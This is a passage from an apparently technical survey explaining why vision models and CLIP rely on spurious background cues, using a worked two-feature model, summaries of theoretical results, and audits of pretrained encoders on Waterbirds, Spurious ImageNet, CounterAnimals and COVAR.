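A model with only two weights partly explains why networks trained on Waterbirds rely on the background. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The core feature, such as the shape of the bill, has the value 0.3y, so it always agrees with the label in sign. The background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. The difference in size between the two features represents a difference in what Hermann and colleagues called availability.

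The model multiplies the core feature by a weight c and the background by a weight b, and adds the results. A positive total means "waterbird". Multiplying the total by y gives the margin m, which is positive when the answer is right and larger when the model is more confident in the right answer. The margin is 0.3c + b when the background matches and 0.3c − b for the exceptions. The usual training error for each picture, called logistic loss or cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps, and each picture's influence on a step is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided, almost 1 when it is confidently wrong and almost 0 when it is confidently right.

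Both weights start at zero, so every picture has strength 0.5. The gradient for the core weight has size 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The gradient for the background weight has size 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, because 95% of the pictures push the weight up and 5% push it down. The background weight therefore grows three times as fast. Its contribution to the margin of a matching picture grows ten times as fast, because the core weight is multiplied by 0.3.

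Suppose the background weight is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and the core weight is still close to zero. This background weight is the best value for a model that uses only the background, since it corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Matching pictures now have strength 0.05 and exceptions have strength 0.95. The core gradient has dropped to 0.3 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0285, less than a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the 5% of pictures that are exceptions.

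In practice the two weights grow together, so the background weight peaks a little lower, at about 2.5 after about 50 steps with a step size of 1. The model misclassifies every exception until roughly step 250, when the core feature outweighs the background.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a similar effect, in which the most frequent features of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strengths. If s₁ is the strength of one feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to another, the first feature starves the second when dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, meaning that strengthening the first would weaken the network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with cross-entropy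 loss when the first feature is stronger and the two overlap slightly in the training examples.

In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved clusters of points. When the clusters overlapped horizontally, the network used both coordinates and produced a curved boundary. When a slight shift made it just possible to separate the clusters with a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard ways of limiting overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

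Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores instead of large weights. A network then gains less from becoming very confident through one feature. On Coloured MNIST, where colour misleads in the test pictures, ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy, spectral decoupling 68.4%, and training on greyscale digits 73.0%. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the ordinary and decoupled networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour cue. But the decoupled network was less confident about it, which let the digit's shape outweigh colour in complete pictures. The experiment shows that the penalty can change what a network learns. It doesn't show how well the penalty would work against an unknown cue, because the researchers used the test conditions to choose their settings.

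Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that if the strongest features remain reliable, ignoring weaker ones protects a network from overfitting.

### When longer training helps

With only two features, longer training does correct the answers. Once a model classifies every training picture correctly, gradient descent on logistic loss keeps enlarging the weights, and their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest squared norm (the sum of their squares) that gives every picture a margin of at least 1. Here both 0.3c + b and 0.3c − b must reach 1. Any nonzero background weight b lowers one of them, so the solution sets b to 0 and c to 3.33, with a squared norm of 11.1.

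Training approaches this solution extremely slowly. In the example, the background weight settles near ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47 while the core weight grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, attribute such delays to a statistical skew in the data. They prove that the ratio of the background's contribution to the core feature's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Once the 1/ln t term dominates, halving the ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

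To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training picture, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, which depends on which pictures are in the set, not on how often each appears. Networks trained on the unequal set still relied more on the cue than those trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. This is good evidence that the training process itself has an effect.

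### Memorising the exceptions

A real photograph also contains details that occur in no other picture, such as a particular twig or pattern of noise. A large enough model can use them to memorise individual pictures. To add this to the example, we can use 100 training pictures, five of them exceptions, and give each picture its own noise coordinate, which has size 2 in that picture and is zero in all the others.

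A model can now set the background weight to 1, which gives the 95 matching pictures a margin of 1 and the five exceptions a margin of −1. A private weight of 1 for each exception adds 2 to its margin, raising it to 1. These six weights have a combined squared norm of 6. If the model ignores the background, the smallest squared norm it can reach is 7.7. It does so by partly memorising all 100 pictures, with a core weight of 2.31 supplying 0.69 of each margin and private weights supplying the rest.

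| Solution | Core weight | Background weight | Squared norm | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 3.33 | 0 | 11.1 | 1.00 |
| Core feature, all pictures partly memorised | 2.31 | 0 | 7.7 | 0.69 |
| Background, exceptions memorised | 0 | 1 | 6.0 | −1.00 |
| Cheapest of all | 1.11 | 0.58 | 3.7 | −0.25 |

The solution with the smallest weights combines the three kinds of feature. It classifies all 100 training pictures correctly but gets every new exception wrong, because the weights that memorise individual training pictures don't help with a picture the model has never seen. Longer training can't correct this, because it brings the model closer to this same solution.

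The model also memorises the exceptions faster than it learns the core feature. When the background weight is 2.94 and all other weights are zero, the next step adds about 0.038 to an exception's margin through its private coordinate and 0.009 through the core feature. The exceptions had supplied half of the core gradient, but they contribute little to it once the model has memorised them.

The result depends on the number of pictures. With 1,000 pictures, 50 of them exceptions, a model that relied on the background and memorised the exceptions would have a squared norm of 51. A model that ignored the background would have a squared norm of only 10.6, since using a perfect core feature never requires more than 11.1. The mixture with the smallest norm would then classify new exceptions correctly. For the model to favour the background again with 1,000 pictures, the private details would have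 to be more distinctive, so that each picture could be memorised with a smaller weight.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the corresponding property of real data a geometric skew. When they fitted maximum-margin models to digits and to CIFAR-10 pictures without any added cue, the norm grew with the number of pictures. Fitting only the few exceptions therefore takes a much smaller norm than fitting every picture, so a model can reduce its norm by using the cue for the majority. Let r be the norm needed for the exceptions divided by the norm needed for all pictures, both without the cue. They prove that a cue of size 1 has a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. The lower limit is positive only when r is below 1/4. In the example with 100 pictures, r is about 0.38, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the background, although the direct calculation shows that it does.

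### Larger models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied models with far more parameters than they need to fit the training data. They gave the rare groups extra weight in the training loss so that each group counted equally. On Waterbirds, they trained models of increasing size on features from a fixed, pretrained network. A small model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best model large enough to fit every training picture had a worst-group error of 42.4%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few men are blond, the worst-group error for hair colour rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for large ones. Average error fell with size on both datasets. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so these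 results don't mean that small models avoid shortcuts under ordinary training.

They argue that training favours solutions that memorise fewer pictures. They analyse a linear model in which the core feature is noisy and the cue is almost noise-free. A model that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every picture where noise makes that feature misleading. Those pictures are a fixed share of the dataset, so their number grows with it. The example above has no such pictures because its core feature is perfect. If exceptions are rare enough, the model that uses the cue has the smaller norm. The theorem covers the case where exceptions make up at most one picture in 2,001, and shows that the error on the worst group is then at least two thirds.

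The analysis also explains why giving exceptions extra weight failed in large models. Counting an exception twenty times doesn't change the smallest model weights that classify it correctly, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Removing pictures from the larger groups changes that solution. In the example, training on five matching pictures and five exceptions would give the background a weight of zero. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the CelebA groups by removing pictures, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, even though it trained on only 3.4% of the data.

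### Simplicity bias

So far, both the core feature and the background have been simple numbers that a linear model can use. In a photograph, recognising a bill takes a more complicated calculation than detecting blue. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules even when more complicated ones would work as well or better, a tendency called simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to use it as accurately as possible. If one class has negative values and the other has positive values, one cut separates them. In a "3-slab" feature, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. Suppose the outer class is equally often at −1 and +1 and the inner class is at 0. The average of label times feature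 is then zero, so in a linear model whose weights are all zero, the gradient for this feature's weight is also zero, even though the feature determines the label.

Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise features, bases its answers almost entirely on the linear feature. This remains true even when the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the 3-slab feature does. In their experiments, networks used a single simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. They also relied on a simple feature that allowed only 95% accuracy instead of complex features that each allowed 100%, even though the same networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

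They also tested deeper networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class combined the digit 0 with a car, and the other combined the digit 1 with a truck. Four common network designs, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs between pictures did not change their output, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from. But the digit always matched the class in this experiment, so the networks met no exceptions that would have made the photograph more useful.

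A definition based on cuts is hard to apply to natural pictures, because nobody knows how many pieces a boundary between ponds and lawns would need. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) give a more general definition, based on whether a network's output stays nearly the same when its input is reduced to a few directions. They prove simplicity bias in this sense for networks with one hidden layer.

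### A loss that always rewards confidence

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias explains what a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn a more predictive feature later or why it prefers one linear feature to another. They attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large margins that comes with logistic loss.

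The main experiment used a linear model with 300 inputs. One input was a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, another was a core feature of size 1 that always agreed, and the rest were noise. The model learned to classify all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test data where the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so shortcut learning does not require an overparameterised model.

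No input was unique to one example here, but the model could still memorise the exceptions by combining noise inputs. If it builds its noise weights from the exceptions' noise, each exception's margin rises in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d. The effect on other examples is random and typically grows only with √d. With enough noise inputs, the model can therefore classify the exceptions correctly without misclassifying the other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut then contributes more to the score than the core feature, provided the shortcut is large enough and fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions.

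Logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, even if they grow much faster for some pictures than others. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that are lowest at a fixed margin. In the two-feature model, equal margins require 0.3c + b = 0.3c − b, so b = 0. They prove the corresponding result for their linear task with noise, but only when the model has fewer weights than examples. The argument fails with private coordinates, because the solution with the smallest weights already gives each of the 100 pictures a margin of exactly 1 but misclassifies new exceptions. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that large models have many equal-margin solutions, so their theorem doesn't explain why the new losses helped the large networks they tested.

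When the researchers chose settings without group labels, the losses raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to between 74.5% and 78.7% on Waterbirds, and from 57.5% to between 70.3% and 76.7% on CelebA. These figures are averages of only two runs. When the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy instead, ordinary training reached 72.8% on CelebA and spectral decoupling reached 81.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported 40.4% and 83.2% for the same two methods, so much of the advantage they found may have come from poorly chosen settings for ordinary training.

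### Penalties on large weights

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse how this penalty affects reliance on a spurious feature in linear regression, which predicts a number by minimising squared error. To measure the reliance, they pair each background with an unrelated object and calculate the covariance between the model's new output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

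A penalty on large weights can make a model use the background even when the core feature is enough to predict the label. Suppose the core feature equals the label, the background agrees with it 95% of the time, and both have size 1, so their correlation is 0.9. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the background. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared norm of the weights, they become 0.725 and 0.225. The model then makes small errors, but splitting the weight between the two correlated features reduces the squared norm from 1 to 0.58.

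Bombari and Mondelli derive a formula for a model's reliance on the background when the number of features is large and comparable to the number of examples. Reliance depends on how closely the background correlates with the core feature and on how simple the background is, which they relate to how concentrated its variation is in one direction. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising, so a developer who chooses the penalty by that error will choose a model that uses the background. For a non-linear model with many random features, they show that extra parameters act like a change in the penalty.

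In regression with more examples than features, removing the penalty on large weights stops the model from relying systematically on the irrelevant cue. This may not help in classification, because gradient descent on logistic loss favours small weights even without a penalty.

### How well the assumptions fit deep networks

The proofs cover models much simpler than the networks in use.

| Result | Model | Data |
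|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Extremely wide network with fixed features, cross-entropy | Two classes, two slightly overlapping features |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Linear, exponential or logistic loss | Perfect core feature, two-valued cue |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Linear, far more noise features than examples | Noisy core feature, almost noise-free cue, very rare exceptions |
| Shah and colleagues | One hidden layer, hinge loss, only the first layer trained | One linear and one 3-slab feature, random noise |
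| Puli and colleagues | Linear, logistic loss | Perfect core feature, large cue, few exceptions |
| Bombari and Mondelli | Linear or random features, squared error | Normally distributed features |

The assumption of fixed features does not hold for most deep networks, because training changes the encoder as well as the final weights. A network can strengthen a weak core feature during training, which none of the linear models can do. The assumption of a perfect core feature is reasonable for Waterbirds but less so for X-rays, where the visible signs of a disease may be ambiguous. Sagawa's noisy core feature describes X-rays better.

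Deep networks often fit nearly all their training pictures, as the arguments about memorising require. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers that reached close to 99% accuracy on the training pictures of Waterbirds, but only 46% to 70% worst-group accuracy on the test pictures.

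Le and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions, keeping the total number of pictures the same.

| Exceptions among training pictures of each bird type | Waterbirds on land, correct | Landbirds on water, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 25% | 74% | 95% |
| 5% | 46% | 78% |
| 0% | 22% | 34% |

Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell as such birds became rarer in training, as the theory predicts. But nearly every explanation in this section predicts the same trend, so the experiment can't show which mechanism was responsible. Even when training included none of these birds, the network classified some of them correctly, so it had learned something about the birds themselves.

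### Captions that name only the object

Models such as CLIP learn from pictures and captions instead of fixed labels. An image encoder converts each picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. Each step of contrastive training makes a picture's vector more similar to its own caption's vector and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. The picture's vector represents the whole scene, but the caption may be only "a photo of a landbird". If most pictures with that caption show woodland, moving the caption's vector closer to theirs also moves it closer to the vectors for woodland.

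The two-feature model describes a simplified version of this process. Suppose there are only two captions, "landbird" and "waterbird", and the image encoder stays fixed. The model chooses between the captions using the difference between their vectors, which plays the same role as the weights b and c. Contrastive training then produces the same ratio of gradients, so the weight on the background grows three times as fast as the weight on the core feature. The model comes to associate the background with "landbird", so a picture of trees without any bird would be closer to "landbird" than to "waterbird".

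Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give a formal account of such links. They write v for the vector of a picture, u for that of its caption, and uₛ for a description of the background that the caption leaves out. The probability that the model assigns to the caption is an average over possible backgrounds:

p(u | v) = ∫ p(u | v, uₛ) p(uₛ | v) duₛ

Under one definition, a model is biased towards a particular background if p(u | v) ≈ p(u | v, uₛ) and p(v | u) ≈ p(v | u, uₛ), where u is the caption, v is the picture and uₛ is a description of the background. Adding that description then makes almost no difference, because the model already treats the background as implied by the picture and by the caption. For example, "a photo of a landbird" would match the same pictures as "a photo of a landbird in a forest".

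The theorem states that such a model will favour "landbird" when the picture shows a waterbird on land. But the proof assumes that the probability of the correct caption, "waterbird", is already close to zero for this picture, which is most of the conclusion. The definition is more useful because it describes the link between background and word without this assumption. Neither the definition nor the theorem specifies how often a background must accompany a word before training creates the link.

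How strongly a model associates trees with "landbird" probably depends on the other captions as well as on how often the two appear together. If every picture in a batch shows woodland, trees don't help to match pictures with captions, so training does little to link them with "landbird". They help a great deal if the batch also contains ducks on ponds. Captions that mention the trees could weaken the link, but only if "forest" also appears with other animals. If it appeared only beside "landbird", no training examples would separate the two words.

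## Audits of large pretrained encoders

Someone who downloads a pretrained image model usually doesn't know which cues its training pictures contained. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs for each of its 1,000 categories, and nobody has recorded everything that appears beside the objects. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures and has kept the dataset private. An auditor therefore has to find candidate cues in the finished model, then test whether they change its output.

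### Inspecting the neurons behind a category

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for cues in a ResNet-50's representation, which consists of the outputs of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to something recognisable, such as water or a bird's head. They used a network trained to resist adversarial examples because its neurons are easier to interpret. Altering a picture to increase the output of one of these neurons makes a recognisable pattern appear, whereas with an ordinary network the alteration usually looks like noise.

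They measured a neuron's importance for a category as its average output on pictures that the network assigned to the category, multiplied by the neuron's weight in the category's score. They then examined the five most important neurons for each of 232 categories, or 1,160 neuron-category pairs. For each pair, five online workers looked at the pictures that activated the neuron most strongly, along with heat maps, and decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

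The majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 pairs, spread over 93 categories. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they did so for all five neurons. The 93 categories are not a reliable estimate for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi selected categories on which existing models were especially accurate or inaccurate.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary networks relied on the same features. For each pair of category and neuron, they took the 65 training pictures of the category that activated the neuron most and added random noise where the neuron's heat map was bright. They chose noise because blacking out a region would have produced pictures unlike any in the training data. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least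 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the duck's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 categories, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

Across categories, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. This comparison is less convincing than the one for drakes because the spurious and core regions came from partly different sets of pictures. The regions can also differ in size, so one may receive more noise than the other. For individual categories, Singla and Feizi also compared regions that received similar amounts of noise and found similar trends.

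### Pictures that contain the cue but not the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues use the term "harmful spurious features" for irrelevant cues that are enough by themselves to produce a label. By contrast, a classifier that needs water to recognise a drake might still not call an empty pond a drake. The paper describes two kinds of error that harmful features cause. A classifier may extend a category to things outside it, as when it labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". It may also confuse two categories that share a cue. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so a classifier may label a fountain "fireboat".

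A ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 categories, and one neuron can respond to different things in different categories. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore examined combinations of neurons. For each category, they multiplied every entry in the representation by its weight, which gave a list of contributions to the category's score. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists varied most among the category's training pictures. If α₁ is the contribution from the first direction, α₂ from the second and so on, the score is

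score = α₁ + α₂ + … + a constant

For hummingbirds, α₂ was high in pictures with a bird feeder. About 15% of the training pictures showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. The five most important single neurons had not revealed this cue, because they responded to similar pictures.

The researchers chose which directions to inspect by starting from a plain grey picture and altering it to increase α. They did this for 128 directions in each category and kept the ten whose altered pictures made the network most confident in the category. One of the researchers then looked at these altered pictures, along with the training pictures with the highest α and their Grad-CAM maps. This took about 45 seconds per category and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 categories remained. The single-neuron method, applied to all of ImageNet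 with less strict criteria, had yielded 630 features in 357 categories.

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test collection, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of their cues. For each cue, they searched 9 million photographs for pictures with a high α and selected 75 in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the object absent. Graffiti produced the label "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves produced "koala". The photographs are unedited, so traces of editing can't explain the errors.

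The network used for the search gave "hummingbird" a probability of 78% to 94% in ten example pictures without a hummingbird. An ImageNet classifier is limited to 1,000 labels, which don't include "bird feeder", so "hummingbird" might be a reasonable guess, but these probabilities are much too high for a guess. Some of the pictures showed bees on a feeder, and "bee" is an available label.

Neuhaus and colleagues measured a model's reliance on a cue with an AUC, which is the probability that, for example, a real picture of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a picture with only the cue. A model that ignored the cue should score close to 1. The network used for the search averaged 0.630 over the 100 categories. When the researchers removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from its scores, the average rose to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test pictures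 fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The increase is good evidence that those directions helped cause the errors.

The AUC doesn't measure how often a model would make such errors in use. The researchers included a picture only if at least two of four classifiers mislabeled it, so easier pictures of feeders are missing. This selection probably also makes the four classifiers, and others like them, look worse than models that make different mistakes.

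### Comparing pictures with and without the cue

Another way to audit a model is to calculate its spurious gap for pictures of one category:

spurious gap = accuracy with the cue − accuracy without the cue

The same subtraction works for false detections, measured on pictures without the object. If a model reports a hummingbird in 30% of pictures of empty feeders and 2% of pictures of empty gardens, the gap is 28 percentage points.

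Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, used the accuracy gap to search for cues in CLIP. CLIP can classify a picture without further training, by choosing the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. The researchers ran an object detector on ImageNet pictures to record what else was in them, then ranked the detected objects by their gaps. A person still had to judge whether a high-ranking object was spurious, because part of the labelled object can also have a large gap. A taxi's yellow paint can, for example, since models may miss taxis of other colours.

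CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder had the largest accuracy gap for pacifiers, which it often misclassified as water bottles when no baby was present. Yang and colleagues give this gap as 69.1 percentage points in their text but 62.1 in their table. On ImageNet's separate validation pictures, the gap was 69.2 points, and accuracy without a baby was 30.8%. The gap was 45.2 points for can openers with and without a can, and 18.5 for erasers with and without a hand.

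These gaps may be somewhat exaggerated. When researchers compare thousands of combinations of object and category, some of the largest gaps are probably large partly by chance. The validation set is a weak check because it has only 50 pictures per category. Pictures with and without the cue can also differ in other ways. For example, a pacifier in a baby's mouth is seen from a different angle than one in its packaging, which may explain some of the gap.

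Waterbirds largely avoids this problem because its makers chose the backgrounds themselves. The table shows results for three versions of CLIP that had not been trained on Waterbirds. The first row comes from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022), and the other two come from Yang and colleagues.

| Version of CLIP | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
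|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's released model | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-50 encoder | 91.6% | 59.0% | 93.4% | 44.9% |
| Large vision transformer | 55.6% | 34.0% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

All three models were less accurate when the background didn't match the bird, so they had learned the link between birds and backgrounds from their own training data. The large transformer had lower worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-50 (34.0% versus 44.9%). But changing the background lowered the transformer's accuracy by only 22 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds, compared with 33 and 49 points for the ResNet-50. The transformer's low worst-group accuracy came mostly from a tendency to answer "landbird", even for waterbirds on water.

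That tendency may depend on the captions the tester chooses. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for a large CLIP transformer of nearly the same design. One likely reason for the difference is that the two tests used different captions for the two kinds of bird, since the captions determine the boundary between CLIP's answers. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore result from badly chosen captions as well as from a shortcut.

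### How much of the CounterAnimals gap is due to backgrounds

Unlike Waterbirds, CounterAnimals consists of ordinary photographs. They show 45 kinds of animal and come from iNaturalist, a website where people share observations of nature. The Common half shows animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and the Counter half shows them in less typical ones, such as polar bears on dirt. Models are consistently more accurate on the Common half, which the benchmark's makers attributed to reliance on backgrounds.

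The makers used CLIP's own accuracy to separate the two halves, so any other property that makes animals hard for CLIP could also be more frequent in the Counter half. The selection also complicates comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers, since a classifier with different weaknesses might have a smaller accuracy gap between the halves when the pictures were chosen for CLIP's mistakes.

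Rubinstein and colleagues tested whether the backgrounds caused the gap by removing them. They used a segmentation program, which finds the outlines of objects, to cut out each animal, then placed it on plain grey, enlarged it to fill the picture and gave the result to CLIP. The gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 percentage points instead of disappearing, so they conclude that the Counter pictures are also harder for other reasons.

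They report a smaller reduction, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an additional input. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and could use it. The result with grey backgrounds is also only approximate. Enlarging the animals removes differences in their size, so the background may account for less than the full 6.5-point drop in the gap. But an inaccurate outline can leave some snow around a polar bear, so the background may also account for part of the remaining 8.5 points.

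Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by classifying CLIP's errors. They grouped similar patches of a picture into clusters, then blocked attention to one cluster at a time in every layer of the encoder. The more this reduced the similarity between the picture and a caption, the more important the cluster was. This gave them a heat map for the label that CLIP had wrongly chosen. They called the error background-driven if the map mainly covered the background.

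CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the Common pictures and 46.6% of the Counter pictures. Backgrounds caused 6.23% of the errors on Common pictures and 7.26% of those on Counter pictures, which works out to about 2.0% of all Common pictures and 3.4% of all Counter pictures. By this measure, backgrounds explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most of the other errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

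This estimate is much lower than the 6.5 points in the experiment with grey backgrounds, and the use of different CLIP models probably doesn't explain the whole difference. As with the sheep classifier, a heat map can't mark a cue that is missing from the picture. If CLIP labels a polar bear on dirt "brown bear" because there is no snow, the map marks the animal and the error doesn't count as background-driven. Agarwal and colleagues' figure is therefore probably too low.

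Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, that varies one thing at a time. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They then made further versions with a different size, viewpoint, position or orientation, for a total of 396,000 pictures. Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP by 23.8 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimals.

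Shrinking the objects had the largest effect of any change, roughly doubling the background-driven share of errors for most models. This is plausible because a small object gives a model less evidence to use. But the heat maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in one common version of CLIP, and a small object may occupy only a few cells. Some of the increase could therefore come from maps that spill over the object's edges.

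### Components of CLIP's representation

All these audits start from pictures or labels that somebody has selected. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead searched CLIP's representation for anything that influenced its answers unexpectedly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each representation x from a few patterns out of a large set:

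x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

Each v is a fixed pattern, each a is the strength of that pattern in the current picture, and b is a constant. Their autoencoders had 30,000 patterns, called components, of which at most 64 could be active in any picture. They named each component after the ImageNet category that best matched the pictures in which it was most active.

Dreyer and colleagues estimated a component's contribution to the match between a picture and a caption by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the match with respect to that strength. They flagged contributions more than three standard deviations above the component's average. For example, a component with a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.01 contributes about 0.03. If its average contribution is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, this is four standard deviations above average and would be flagged. They also flagged components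 that contributed a lot but didn't match any expected label well. This second test depends on the list of labels, since a sensible component can look odd if the list has no word for it.

Applied to several sizes of CLIP, the method found hundreds of unexpected components, including in the larger versions. Some came from words with more than one meaning, such as "crane", and some from compound nouns, so that a picture of a cabbage might match the caption "cabbage butterfly". Others responded to writing in the picture or to peculiarities of the training data. The first two kinds are failures of language and don't require a misleading cue in the picture, so not every unexpected component is a spurious correlation.

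Dreyer and colleagues also found that classifying pictures by matching them to captions with CLIP was less vulnerable to a dataset's spurious correlations than training a new linear classifier on CLIP's representations. This makes sense because the vector for a caption is fixed in advance, while the new classifier's weights adapt to whatever predicts the label in the dataset. In one test, a skin lesion classifier trained on CLIP's representations relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust. An encoder that passes an audit with captions may therefore still supply a classifier trained on it with the information for a shortcut.

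### Whether more data and larger models help

More data could weaken a spurious correlation by adding pictures that break it, or by giving the cue its own label. Results on Spurious ImageNet suggest that the second effect is important. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, has separate labels for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags. Training on ImageNet-21k before the usual 1,000 categories raised the average AUC from 0.803 to 0.910 for a ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and from 0.850 to 0.917 for a vision transformer. Predictions for some categories, such as flagpoles and bookshops, still depended strongly on their cues.

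Much larger collections did not improve on this. ImageNet classifiers based on CLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned pictures, scored 0.879 and 0.912. One possible explanation is that a web caption may mention only the hummingbird in a picture that also shows a feeder, while ImageNet-21k pictures labelled "bird feeder" train the network to treat the feeder as something else. Neuhaus and colleagues did not test this separately, and the models also differ in design and training.

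Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models on COVAR. Several of the models share a design or a training set, which allows closer comparisons. The table shows results for pictures where only the background changed. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors driven by the background.

| Encoder | Training data | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
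|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | OpenAI, 400 million pictures | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
| ViT-L | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 |
| ViT-L | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 |
| ViT-H (larger) | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG (largest) | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 |

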